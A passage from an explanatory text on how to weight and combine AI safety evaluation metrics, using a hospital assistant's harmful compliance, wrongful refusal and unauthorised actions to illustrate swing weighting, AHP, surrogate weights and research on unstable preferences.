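If each group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, the earlier weights (0.50 for harmful compliance, 0.25 for each of the others) again leave versions A and B tied at 0.625. The committee might instead decide that doing well on both harmful compliance and unauthorised actions is worth less than the sum of the two, because both partly protect patients from the same harm. If it lowers that pair's weight from 0.75 to 0.60, A's score falls to 0.58. B now scores higher than A because its calculation doesn't use that pair's weight, so its score stays at 0.625.

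The method sorts values across metrics, which makes sense only if 0.60 on one metric is as good as 0.60 on another. The additive formula doesn't require this. The method also reduces to an ordinary weighted sum as long as the order of the values stays the same, so it can only approximate a true product, such as harmful drafts times miss share.

The main drawback of all these methods is the number of judgements they require. The table shows how many numbers people must supply in addition to the value functions.

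| Method | Three metrics | Eight metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Profile with no total | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 7 |
| Multiplicative form | 3 | 8 |
| Choquet integral, interactions between pairs only | 5 | 35 |
| Multilinear form, or full Choquet integral | 6 | 254 |

According to Lorenz and colleagues, MYRIAD can learn its model from simple information that a decision maker provides. That reduces the number of questions, but a few dozen comparisons can't determine 254 numbers. A profile doesn't need those numbers, but its readers have to work out the interactions themselves. An evaluator could help them by showing the filter's net benefit at several draft rates.

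Analysing even two objectives can take a lot of work. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes Keeney's early study of a blood bank, which had to balance running short of a patient's blood type against throwing away expired blood. After detailed discussions with the bank's staff, the analysts concluded that the two objectives weren't independent and fitted a non-linear function. The department considers such work an order of magnitude more demanding than adding up scores. It is mostly done by specialist consultants, on problems with high uncertainty and high stakes, such as nuclear waste. The release of a highly capable AI model may justify that expense, but a six-month trial of a messaging assistant probably doesn't.

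### How far an approximation will do

Many analysts add up scores without believing that independence holds exactly. The department defends this practice and credits Keeney and Raiffa with showing that an additive model is often a robust approximation to a full utility analysis. It finds the practice easiest to defend when predictions of performance are rough, when the aim is a shortlist, or when other considerations will shape the final choice. People can also follow and challenge a simple sum more easily than a function with 254 coefficients.

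The defence is good as long as the interaction is too small to change the ranking. If every model being compared drafts between 8 and 12 harmful answers per 1,000, the stricter filter prevents between 3.2 and 4.8 of them. That always exceeds the loss of 2, so an additive score leads to the right decision about this filter.

A single value for the filter doesn't suit every model when the number of harmful drafts ranges from 1 to 10. An evaluator who valued the filter at the middle of that range, 5.5 drafts, would credit it with preventing 2.2 harmful answers and recommend it for every model. For the model with 1 harmful draft, following this advice would add 1.6 to a burden of 2.5. Testing more requests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it comes from the formula rather than the data.

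Developers who optimise for the score can make the approximation worse. A developer whose model drafts 1 harmful answer per 1,000 could raise its rating by making its filter stricter, even though its users would be worse off. To prevent this, the evaluator can state the range of harmful-draft rates for which the score is valid and assess systems outside that range separately.

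## Assigning the weights

If the hospital's committee is satisfied that it can add up its three metrics, it needs a weight for each. These weights depend on the range considered for each metric, so asking people how important each metric is, as in many weighting procedures, is too vague.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting includes each metric's range in the question put to the committee. The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that most proponents of this kind of analysis use it. The committee imagines an assistant at the worst level considered on every metric. This assistant complies with 10% of harmful requests, wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate ones and takes 10 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks. The committee then asks which of these failures the developer should eliminate if it could eliminate only one.

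Suppose the committee picks harmful compliance. That swing, from 10% to zero, gets 100 points and becomes the standard for the others. The members think that eliminating the unauthorised actions would be worth 80% as much, so it gets 80. They give only 20 to wrongful refusal, since a patient whom the assistant refuses can usually telephone a nurse later. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the three versions score:

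V(A) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.67

V(B) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.61

V(C) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.49

The manual also explains how to do this in a group. Once the group has agreed on the largest swing, each member privately writes down a weight for the next swing, which keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point. The facilitator puts the weights on a flip chart, and the people with the highest and lowest explain their reasons. After a discussion, the decision maker or a few senior members settle the weight.

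The committee should then check what its weights imply in raw units. With straight-line value functions, one percentage point of harmful compliance is worth 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks is worth 0.4 / 10 = 0.04, and one percentage point of wrongful refusal is worth 0.1 / 20 = 0.005. The committee would therefore accept up to ten more percentage points of wrongful refusal to cut harmful compliance by one. If the members think ten is too many, the 20 points they gave wrongful refusal were too few.

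Another check is to compare two imaginary assistants. One has 10% harmful compliance and no unauthorised actions, and the other has 2% harmful compliance and 10 unauthorised actions. If they do equally well on wrongful refusal, the weights give them the same total score, since each gets 0.4 from the other two metrics. A committee that clearly prefers one has to change its weights. Some analysts get all their weights from such pairs, without assigning points, by adjusting one number until people have no preference. This is more exact but harder for the people who answer.

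### The same weights on a different range

A metric that everyone considers vital can deserve a small weight if the options barely differ on it. The manual's example is a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist toasts evenly, so his daughter points out that the remaining difference hardly matters. The family gives even toasting 15 points out of 100 and a £12 price difference 30. Safety can likewise get a low weight if all the options are about equally safe.

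Suppose the hospital's committee had ignored the ranges and judged harmful compliance somewhat more important than the other two failures, giving it a weight of 0.4 and giving wrongful refusal and unauthorised actions 0.3 each. On the original ranges, these weights put B ahead. Then an analyst notices that no version exceeds 5% harmful compliance and shortens that range to end at 5%. A's value for harmful compliance falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and B's from 0.50 to zero.

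| Range for harmful compliance | Weights (compliance, refusal, actions) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0 to 5%, same weights | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 0 to 5%, adjusted weights | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Keeping the same weights on the shorter range puts A ahead, although neither the assistants nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. With the weight still at 0.4, halving the range from ten percentage points to five doubles what each point counts for, from 0.04 to 0.08. In the last row, the analyst corrects for this by cutting the weight to 0.2, because the new swing is half as large, and then rescaling all three weights to add up to 1, which puts B ahead again.

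"Importance" weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can therefore support choosing either version. Swing weighting avoids this problem if people take the ranges into account, but in experiments they often adjust the weights too little.

Published scores can hide the same problem. Suppose harmfulness counts for 20% of a safety score, but the models range only from 1% to 3% on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 100%. Harmfulness can then make their totals differ by at most 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, though a reader who sees only the weight might assume it has a fair amount of influence. The saturated benchmarks in HELM Safety's average likewise have little influence on its ranking. A developer or rater that publishes weights also needs to publish the range of model scores on each metric.

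### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is one of the most widely used methods for setting weights. People compare two metrics at a time and rate their relative importance in words, which the analyst converts into numbers: 1 for equally important, 3 for moderately more important, 5 for strongly, 7 for very strongly and 9 for overwhelmingly, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 for answers in between. If compliance gets a 5 over refusal, refusal automatically gets 1/5 over compliance.

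| | Compliance | Actions | Refusal | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.154 | 0.57 |
| Unauthorised actions | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.260 | 0.33 |
| Wrongful refusal | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.10 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the numbers in each row of the matrix and takes the cube root, then divides each of the three results by their sum. Saaty's own calculation uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three metrics and usually very similar ones when there are more.

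These answers are slightly inconsistent. If compliance is twice as important as actions, and actions are four times as important as refusal, then compliance should be eight times as important as refusal, but the committee said five. AHP measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, is 3.025, and it would be exactly 3 if the answers were perfectly consistent. The inconsistency is (λ − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.012, and dividing it by about 0.58, the average inconsistency of random answers, gives a ratio of 0.02. By Saaty's rule of thumb, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable.

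People like pairwise comparisons, and the redundant answers can reveal mistakes. But a low consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. The committee could answer consistently about "importance" without having any ranges in mind. This is one of the objections to AHP that the Department for Communities and Local Government lists, because people state the weights before anyone has set the scales. The verbal scale also lacks a theoretical basis and can force people to be inconsistent. Someone who gives A a 3 over B and B a 5 over C should give A a 15 over C, but the scale stops at 9.

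The number of pairwise comparisons also rises quickly, from three for three metrics to 28 for eight. Swing weighting needs only seven judgements for eight metrics once people have picked the largest swing. *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Wolny, 2025) describes a shorter variant of pairwise comparison, the best-worst method, in which people pick the most and least important metrics and compare the rest only with those two.

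### When adding an option reverses the order of two others

The most serious objection to AHP is that adding a new option can reverse the order of two existing ones. This can happen in the full version, which uses pairwise comparisons to score the options as well as the metrics. It then rescales the scores on each metric to add up to 1, so every option's score depends on which other options are on the list. The Department for Communities and Local Government credits Belton and Gear with first reporting the effect, in 1983, and calls it "alarming".

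Versions A and B can show how this happens. Suppose the committee's comparisons produce scores proportional to the values in the earlier table, and the weights are 0.5 for harmful compliance, 0.3 for unauthorised actions and 0.2 for wrongful refusal. The developer then submits a fourth version that behaves exactly like B.

| Options on the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.286 |
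| A, B, C and a copy of B | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.215 |

Adding the copy changes the leader from B to A. B is strong on wrongful refusal and unauthorised actions, so the copy raises the total on each of those metrics by 47% but the total on harmful compliance by only 25%. AHP divides scores by these totals, which shrinks B's advantages more than A's. With the additive formula on fixed ranges, the same weights give A 0.64 and B 0.62 however many copies the developer adds.

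In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) traced the problem to AHP's principle that people can set the weights at the top of a hierarchy without regard to the levels below. Dyer concluded that the resulting rankings are arbitrary.

Saaty and other defenders of AHP replied that a change in ranking isn't always a mistake. People sometimes judge a thing against a standard from past experience and sometimes against whatever else is available, and the two methods can produce different rankings. A collector may well value a rare print less after a second copy turns up.

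The reply is reasonable for goods whose value depends on scarcity, but the number of copies of B has no bearing on whether A or B harms fewer patients. A public rater that used full AHP would also invite manipulation, since the company behind A could raise A's rank by submitting a model that resembles B.

Value scores can have the same fault, as AHP's defenders point out. If an analyst sets each range by the best and worst options on the list, and keeps the old weights when a new option stretches a range, the ranking can reverse just as it did when the compliance range was shortened. The same fix works for both methods. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) shows that the reversals disappear if the analyst links the weights to the rescaling. In the example, multiplying each weight by the growth in its metric's total before rescaling puts B back in front.

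The committee can keep AHP's pairwise questions and avoid most of the method's problems. It would ask which full-range improvement is worth more, cutting harmful compliance from 10% to zero or cutting unauthorised actions from 10 to zero, and use the answers only to set weights. The scores would come from value functions on fixed ranges.

### Weights from a ranking alone

Sometimes people agree on the order of the swings but not on their size. Rank-order centroid weights turn the order into numbers. With N metrics, the one in position i gets

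wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N)

which for three metrics gives 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. These are the averages of the three most extreme sets of weights that respect the order: all the weight on the top metric, half each on the top two, and a third on each.

The extreme sets are useful in themselves. If one version beats another under all of them, it beats it under every set of weights with that order. Take the order harmful compliance, unauthorised actions, wrongful refusal:

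| Weights (compliance, actions, refusal) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A beats C in every row, so the committee can drop C without assigning any weights. It can't rule out B the same way, because B beats A when the weights are nearly equal. Centroid weights favour A, but using them means assuming a size for each gap that nobody on the committee has stated.

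Researchers test such formulas by simulation. In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) generated random "true" weights and random scores, then counted how often a formula given only the order of the weights picked the same best option as the true weights. Centroid weights did so about 89% of the time with three metrics and three options, and about 80% of the time with nine of each. The Department for Communities and Local Government cites earlier work that found a range of 75 to 85%, with an average loss of only 2% of the score when the formula missed the best option.

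These results depend on how the computer draws the true weights. If it simulates people dividing a fixed number of points among the metrics, the weights fall steeply from the first metric to the last. With three metrics, they average 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which are the centroid weights. If it simulates people rating each metric separately, the weights are flatter, averaging 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15. With 12 metrics and 12 options, centroid weights find the best option about 83% of the time in the steep case and 74% in the flat one. A simpler formula, which gives weights in proportion to 12, 11, 10 and so on, finds it about 73% of the time in the steep case and 88% in the flat one.

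Asking people for the rough size of the gaps, as well as the order, raises the best formula's success rate to about 93% with three metrics and three options. This takes little extra effort for a committee that can meet. The simulations measure only how well a formula recovers people's true weights, not whether those weights are sensible.

### Equal weights

Equal weights are as much a judgement as the committee's ten-to-one rate, although they look neutral because nobody has to defend a number. On the ranges for A, B and C, they make one percentage point of harmful compliance exactly as bad as two points of wrongful refusal or one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, and B wins as a result.

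The best-known defence of equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1979 that adding up a few well-chosen predictors with equal weights forecasts outcomes better than experts' unaided judgement, and often nearly as well as weights fitted to data. His argument is about prediction, and it requires an outcome that someone can eventually observe, predictors on a common scale, and knowledge of whether each predictor rises or falls with the outcome. It is strongest when the predictors tend to rise and fall together and there is too little data to estimate good weights.

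That situation is close to the one facing a rater who has four noisy tests of harmful compliance and wants to know which models will comply most often in real use. Equal weights are a sensible choice for that rater. The hospital's situation is different because its three metrics conflict, and no future observation will show how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one unauthorised action.

*Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) reports that simulations in the 1990s showed it was worth the effort to find better weights than equal ones, which many analysts had doubted. In Lakmayer and Danielson's results, equal weights identify the best of three options 66 to 72% of the time and the best of nine options 47 to 59% of the time. Ranking the metrics by importance, even without any further information about their weights, helps a great deal.

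### Weights calculated from the scores

Some methods take the weights from the test results, without asking anyone. The entropy method is a common one. For each metric, the analyst calculates each option's share pᵢ of the total value and then the entropy of the m shares, which is 1 when all options score the same and lower when they differ:

E = −(1/ln m) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Each metric's weight is proportional to 1 − E, so metrics that separate the options more get more weight. Harmful compliance gets a weight of only 0.09 because the values for A, B and C are fairly close together (0.80, 0.50 and 0.70). Unauthorised actions get 0.55 because C is far behind on that metric.

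| Source of the weights | Compliance | Actions | Refusal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AHP weights, fixed ranges | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Centroid of the ranking | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the scores | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

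Swing weighting, AHP and the centroid all rank A first because they use the same opinion about which failure matters most. Equal weights and entropy weights, which don't use anyone's opinion, rank B first.

Wolny scores entropy weights five out of five for resistance to subjectivity and swing weighting one out of five, but notes that entropy weights ignore how relevant a metric is to the decision. In safety work, that omission is usually reason enough not to use them. If all three versions complied with 9% of harmful requests, the entropy method would give harmful compliance no weight. Swing weights also shrink when the analyst sets the ranges to match a narrow spread of scores, but they reflect both the size of the difference and how much people care about it. Entropy weights also change whenever someone adds a model to the comparison.

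Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose a related method for military simulations, in which software explores more scenarios than a commander could judge one by one. The commander first approves the ethical metrics. The software then weights attributes such as risk to troops by how much their scores vary across scenarios, and the commander chooses among a few courses of action at the end. The researchers accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should get less weight. This is harmless when choosing between two plans with equal casualties, but it plays down the most important fact when deciding whether either plan is acceptable.

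The method also has a technical problem. Akay and colleagues want to give less weight to an attribute whose variance is about the same for every course of action, but their first formula does the reverse. It makes an attribute's weight proportional to the entropy of its variance shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. With two courses of action, an attribute with shares of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 1, and one with shares of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.47, so the first attribute gets about 68% of their combined weight.

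They defend leaving people out of the weighting by assuming that each attribute's utility scale already reflects how important the commander thinks it is. But if that is true, the software can just add the utilities, and multiplying them by statistical weights distorts the commander's judgement.

Statistical weights are still useful for describing the data. An evaluator can use them to see which metrics distinguish the systems from one another and which a shorter report could leave out.

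### Panels simulated by a language model

Assembling experts is slow, so some researchers use a language model instead. Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, did this for cyber ranges, simulated networks where people practise defending infrastructure such as power stations against attack. They asked ChatGPT 5 to act as a panel of four specialists, including a security engineer and a training coordinator, and to make all 45 pairwise comparisons among ten criteria. Realism got a weight of 0.317, security and isolation 0.254, training effectiveness 0.130 and cost 0.016. The consistency ratio was 0.069.

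That ratio is weak evidence of quality, because the model was prompted to check that it was below 0.10. The prompt also included a table describing what earns a score of 1, 3 or 5 on each criterion, but the model was asked to compare the criteria by importance, not by how much an improvement from 1 to 5 on each would be worth.

The weights decided which of the two platforms scored higher. The researchers reported totals of 3.28 for PowerCyber, which uses real industrial equipment, and 2.65 for ENIGMA, a software simulation of a vehicle's network. (The printed weights and scores give PowerCyber about 3.09, which doesn't change the order.) With equal weights, ENIGMA would lead with an average of 2.9 to PowerCyber's 2.4. PowerCyber wins because the simulated panel gave more than half the total weight to realism and security, the only two criteria on which PowerCyber scores higher.

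Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative until human experts have checked them. They also point out that adding policy analysts or compliance auditors to the panel would probably shift the weights towards regulation, assurance or cost. The person who writes the prompt therefore influences the weights by choosing the roles. For the hospital, a simulated panel of security engineers would probably give unauthorised actions more weight than a simulated panel of patients would. Either panel would produce weights that no real patient or engineer had agreed to.

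Before the real meeting, a simulated panel can reveal that a question is ambiguous, and its written reasons give members something specific to dispute. The committee shouldn't use the panel's numbers to choose an assistant unless someone has compared them with the answers of the people whose preferences they are supposed to represent.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | What the weights can justify |
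|---|---|---|
| Up to about seven metrics, and the people responsible can meet | Swing weighting, followed by a check of the exchange rates | A choice among the options, within the stated ranges |
| People find it easier to compare two metrics at a time | AHP questions about full moves, with scores from fixed value functions | The same, if people also accept the exchange rates |
| People agree on the order of the swings but not their size | The extreme sets of weights first, then centroid weights | Dropping an option that loses under every extreme set; otherwise a shortlist |
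| Several noisy tests predict one outcome | Equal weights on a common scale | A forecast or a first screening |
| The evaluator wants to know which metrics separate the systems | Entropy or another statistical method | A description of the data, but no judgement of which harm is worse |
| The real panel has not met yet | A panel simulated by a language model | Changes to the questions, but not a decision |

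## Judging whether the stated weights are stable

In its swing weighting, the hospital's committee gave wrongful refusal 20 points out of 100. The same people might give it 40 if they answered again next month, or if the question took a different form. The difference could arise because they have a settled view of how bad wrongful refusals are and the procedure measures it with some error. It could also arise because they had no such view until somebody asked, and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

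Psychologists can test the first explanation because, if it is true, two sound procedures should agree apart from random error. They have mostly run these tests on gambles, public programmes and everyday choices. None of the experiments described here used AI safety metrics, so applying their results to the hospital is an inference.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose the bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. A student who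 prefers the safe bet should also give it the higher price, but many who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

| Experiment | Students | Kind of price | Safe choices followed by a higher price for the long shot | Long-shot choices followed by a higher price for the safe bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Selling price, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | Buying price, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
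| Third | 14 | Selling price, real winnings | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, each student made every choice and stated every price three times. The researchers reminded the students of their earlier answers before the last round and counted only the final answers.

Carelessness alone can't explain the results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it. No error rates fit the data, and the closest version predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, when one was clearly more common than the other. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated how strongly they preferred the safe bet they had chosen on a four-point scale, and averaged 3.10 when their prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

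According to the researchers, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents less. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

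A safety committee could make the same error if an analyst asked it to price each version of the assistant in dollars a year. Nurses' time already has a price, so members would probably start from the savings and adjust too little for disclosures of patients' records, which have no price. If the members were instead asked to choose between two versions, they might prefer the one they had priced lower.

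### Lives against money

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of an article from 1988, found a similar conflict in a problem about road safety. About 600 people die in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and the transport ministry is considering two programmes:

- Programme X would reduce the number to 500 and cost $55 million a year.
- Programme Y would reduce it to 570 and cost $12 million a year.

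About two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked X. X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, so choosing it implies valuing a life at $610,000 or more. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. For example, someone who thinks X would be as good as Y if X cost $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. Only about 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

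This is called the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to justify. Matching makes them work out an exchange rate between the attributes, so the less important one counts for more than it does when they choose.

Harmful compliance is likely to be the prominent metric in a safety evaluation. Suppose version A complies with 2% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 14% of legitimate ones, while version B complies with 3% and wrongly refuses 6%. A committee that chooses A accepts eight more percentage points of wrongful refusal to avoid one point of harmful compliance. But if the same committee is asked to match the versions, by naming the refusal rate at which A would be only as good as B, it might say 10%. That answer accepts only four more points of wrongful refusal to avoid one point of harmful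 compliance, which implies that B is better. If an overseer gets its weights from matching and its members then reject the winning version because it "feels less safe", the reason may be that they give harmful compliance more weight when choosing than when matching.

### The effect of a longer list

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to an objective when it was divided into more attributes. This happened with several weighting techniques, though less with those that infer weights from judgements about whole options.

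Weber and colleagues think that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes another mechanism, in which people first divide the weight equally among the items shown and then adjust too little towards their actual views.

The second mechanism could decide which assistant the hospital uses. Suppose the committee's earlier weights of 0.5 for harmful compliance, 0.4 for unauthorised actions and 0.1 for wrongful refusal are its real view, but members start from equal weights and move only halfway to that view. Suppose also that when a metric is split into three lines, such as refusals about medicines, appointments and symptoms, each version keeps the same value on every line.

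| List that the committee sees | Resulting weights (compliance, actions, refusal) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three metrics | 0.417, 0.367, 0.217 | 0.618 | 0.638 |
| Harmful compliance split into three | 0.550, 0.300, 0.150 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| Wrongful refusal split into three | 0.350, 0.300, 0.350 | 0.565 | 0.665 |

The committee's real weights favour A by 0.67 to 0.61, but it would choose A only with the list that splits harmful compliance, and B with the other two. The halfway adjustment is only an assumption, but the risk is realistic because most benchmarks test well-known risks, as Yu and colleagues found. A committee that copies its list from the available benchmarks will probably have many lines for toxic language and few for newer harms, and may overweight toxic language for that reason alone.

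Later work qualified the finding. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) pointed out that averages over large groups don't describe individuals and tend towards equal weights. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) looked at individuals and found that splitting an attribute lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others, so an analyst can't correct everyone's answers by the same amount.

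Pöyhönen traces many of these problems to the way people use numbers. People use them mostly to express an order, and they move away from the first number in fairly even steps. Someone who starts by giving the least important of four attributes 10 points might continue with 20, 40 and 70. If the same person started by giving the most important attribute 100, they might continue with 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets half the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

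Verbal scales don't avoid the problem. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments with the analytic hierarchy process, people answered "strongly more important" in 22% of comparisons when the phrase stood for a ratio of 5, and in 18% when it stood for 2.33. They seem to have picked the phrase without much regard for the number behind it. Changing the scale behind the hospital's questionnaire would therefore probably change its weights, even if its members' opinions stayed the same.

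### Weights that stay put when the range changes

A metric's weight should shrink when its range does. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjusted their weights to changes in range less than multiattribute utility theory requires. The error was larger when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers derived the weights by regression.

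An analyst can't correct such people's weights by finding out which range they had imagined. If they answered with a typical range in mind, their weights would be right for that range, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than those elicited over other ranges.

In AI evaluation, ranges are likely to shrink as developers fix the worst failures. In the earlier example, halving the range for harmful compliance meant its weight should fall from 0.40 to 0.25, which kept B in front. If the committee lowered that weight only to 0.35 and split the rest equally between the other two metrics, A would win.

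### Whether there is a weight to find

These experiments could mean that people have weights but crude questions distort them. Paul Slovic went further in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people often construct their preferences when asked, and that the form of the question influences the result. If so, none of the conflicting answers reports a weight the person already had.

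The interviews after the third gambling experiment fit both views. The researchers confronted 11 of the 14 students with their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed one only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The trader could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back for less and start again. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both expressed their true feelings. The nine who gave way may have recognised a mistake, but the interviewer's comments also became more and more directive, so some may just have wanted to please. Slovic's view is most plausible for trade-offs that people have never had to make. A nurse has often seen what happens when a patient waits too long for an answer, but may never have thought about how many wrongly moved appointments would be as bad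 as one such delay.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom objected to stating priorities in advance in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He gave the example of an official who has to rehouse the tenants of condemned buildings. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants suitable homes and avoid friction with their new neighbours, but has no general ranking of these aims. How much a faster move is worth depends on what a particular plan gives up for it, so the official discovers the values by comparing plans. Lindblom also noted that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on values. Two members of the hospital's committee might both want version B with a nurse approving replies about medicines, one to protect patients and the other to protect the hospital from lawsuits. Asking them for weights could start an argument they don't need to settle.

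Some philosophers doubt that an exact exchange rate always exists, even for someone who has thought carefully. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a committee member can't rank an assistant that is better at protecting records against one that is better at answering people in distress. If she regarded them as equally good, she would prefer the first once it was made slightly faster. If she still can't rank them, she doesn't regard them as equal. Raz also argues that valuing certain things involves refusing some trades. In his view, someone who would give up a friend for any sum of money doesn't understand friendship. A doctor may feel the same way about giving up patients' confidentiality for shorter waiting times.

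Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement test but disagrees about what it shows. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that such options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. They are "on a par", like two great artists who worked in different fields. On this view, the committee can still choose reasonably, but an additive score with exact weights misrepresents the choice because it always ranks one option higher or ties them.

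In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the use of preferences as the standard for how AI systems should behave. They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that representing values with a utility function ignores the possibility that some are incommensurable. They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. For the hospital, this would mean asking what a good medical assistant owes its patients. A patient with an urgent question has a claim to an answer, and a weight of 0.1 for wrongful refusal doesn't represent that claim.

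### What decision analysts can answer

Decision analysts don't need to claim that people have weights in mind before anyone asks for them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who had discovered the reversals in the gambling experiments, wrote *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) with Robin Gregory. They compared the analyst to an architect who builds a defensible expression of value rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. They argued that because preferences are constructed, people should construct them slowly and openly, with the objectives, the facts and the conflicts between answers visible to everyone.

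This largely meets Slovic's objection, provided that nobody presents the resulting weights as a measurement of what people wanted all along. The weights are closer to a policy that the committee adopts and has to defend. This approach also gives the analyst more power. An analyst who keeps pressing until the answers agree, as the interviewer did with the students, may produce consistent weights that are partly the analyst's own.

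There is less evidence that careful elicitation removes the errors. Weber and Borcherding (1993) argue in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* that analysts have to know the biases to avoid or reduce them. Pöyhönen found that teaching people the method could reduce the biases, but the groups were small and she calls the result very preliminary. She had seen no reports of these biases in real applications, partly because practitioners didn't check for them.

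Lichtenstein and Slovic instead defend the people who answer, arguing that rough shortcuts save effort and often lead to outcomes that are nearly as good, as long as nobody has set things up to exploit them. That condition often holds for a family choosing a toaster, but it is less safe to assume for a public rater of AI systems, because a developer that knows how the rater's judgements depend on presentation has a commercial reason to supply results in the most flattering form.

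Asking about concrete improvements, such as cutting harmful compliance from 10% to zero, only partly answers Lindblom's objection. Analysts can go further by showing people complete options and inferring weights that would explain their choices, using a family of methods that Danielson describes. The hospital can use these methods because it knows its options, but a regulator writing rules for systems that don't exist yet can't. The regulator should therefore treat its weights as provisional and revise them once it has real cases. Lindblom is right that a committee whose members already agree on an option doesn't need weights to choose it, but an overseer may still need them to explain the choice to outsiders.

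The most useful reply to the philosophers' objection is to stop asking for a single number. In the methods that Pöyhönen calls preference programming, people give intervals for their weights and narrow them until one option ranks above the others. Suppose a member says that one point of harmful compliance is as bad as four to ten points of wrongful refusal. She can't then rank a version with rates of 2% and 14% against one with rates of 3% and 8%, because the first has one point less harmful compliance but six points more wrongful refusal, and six is within her range. She still can't rank them if the first version's refusal rate improves to 13%, which is what happens in the small-improvement test.

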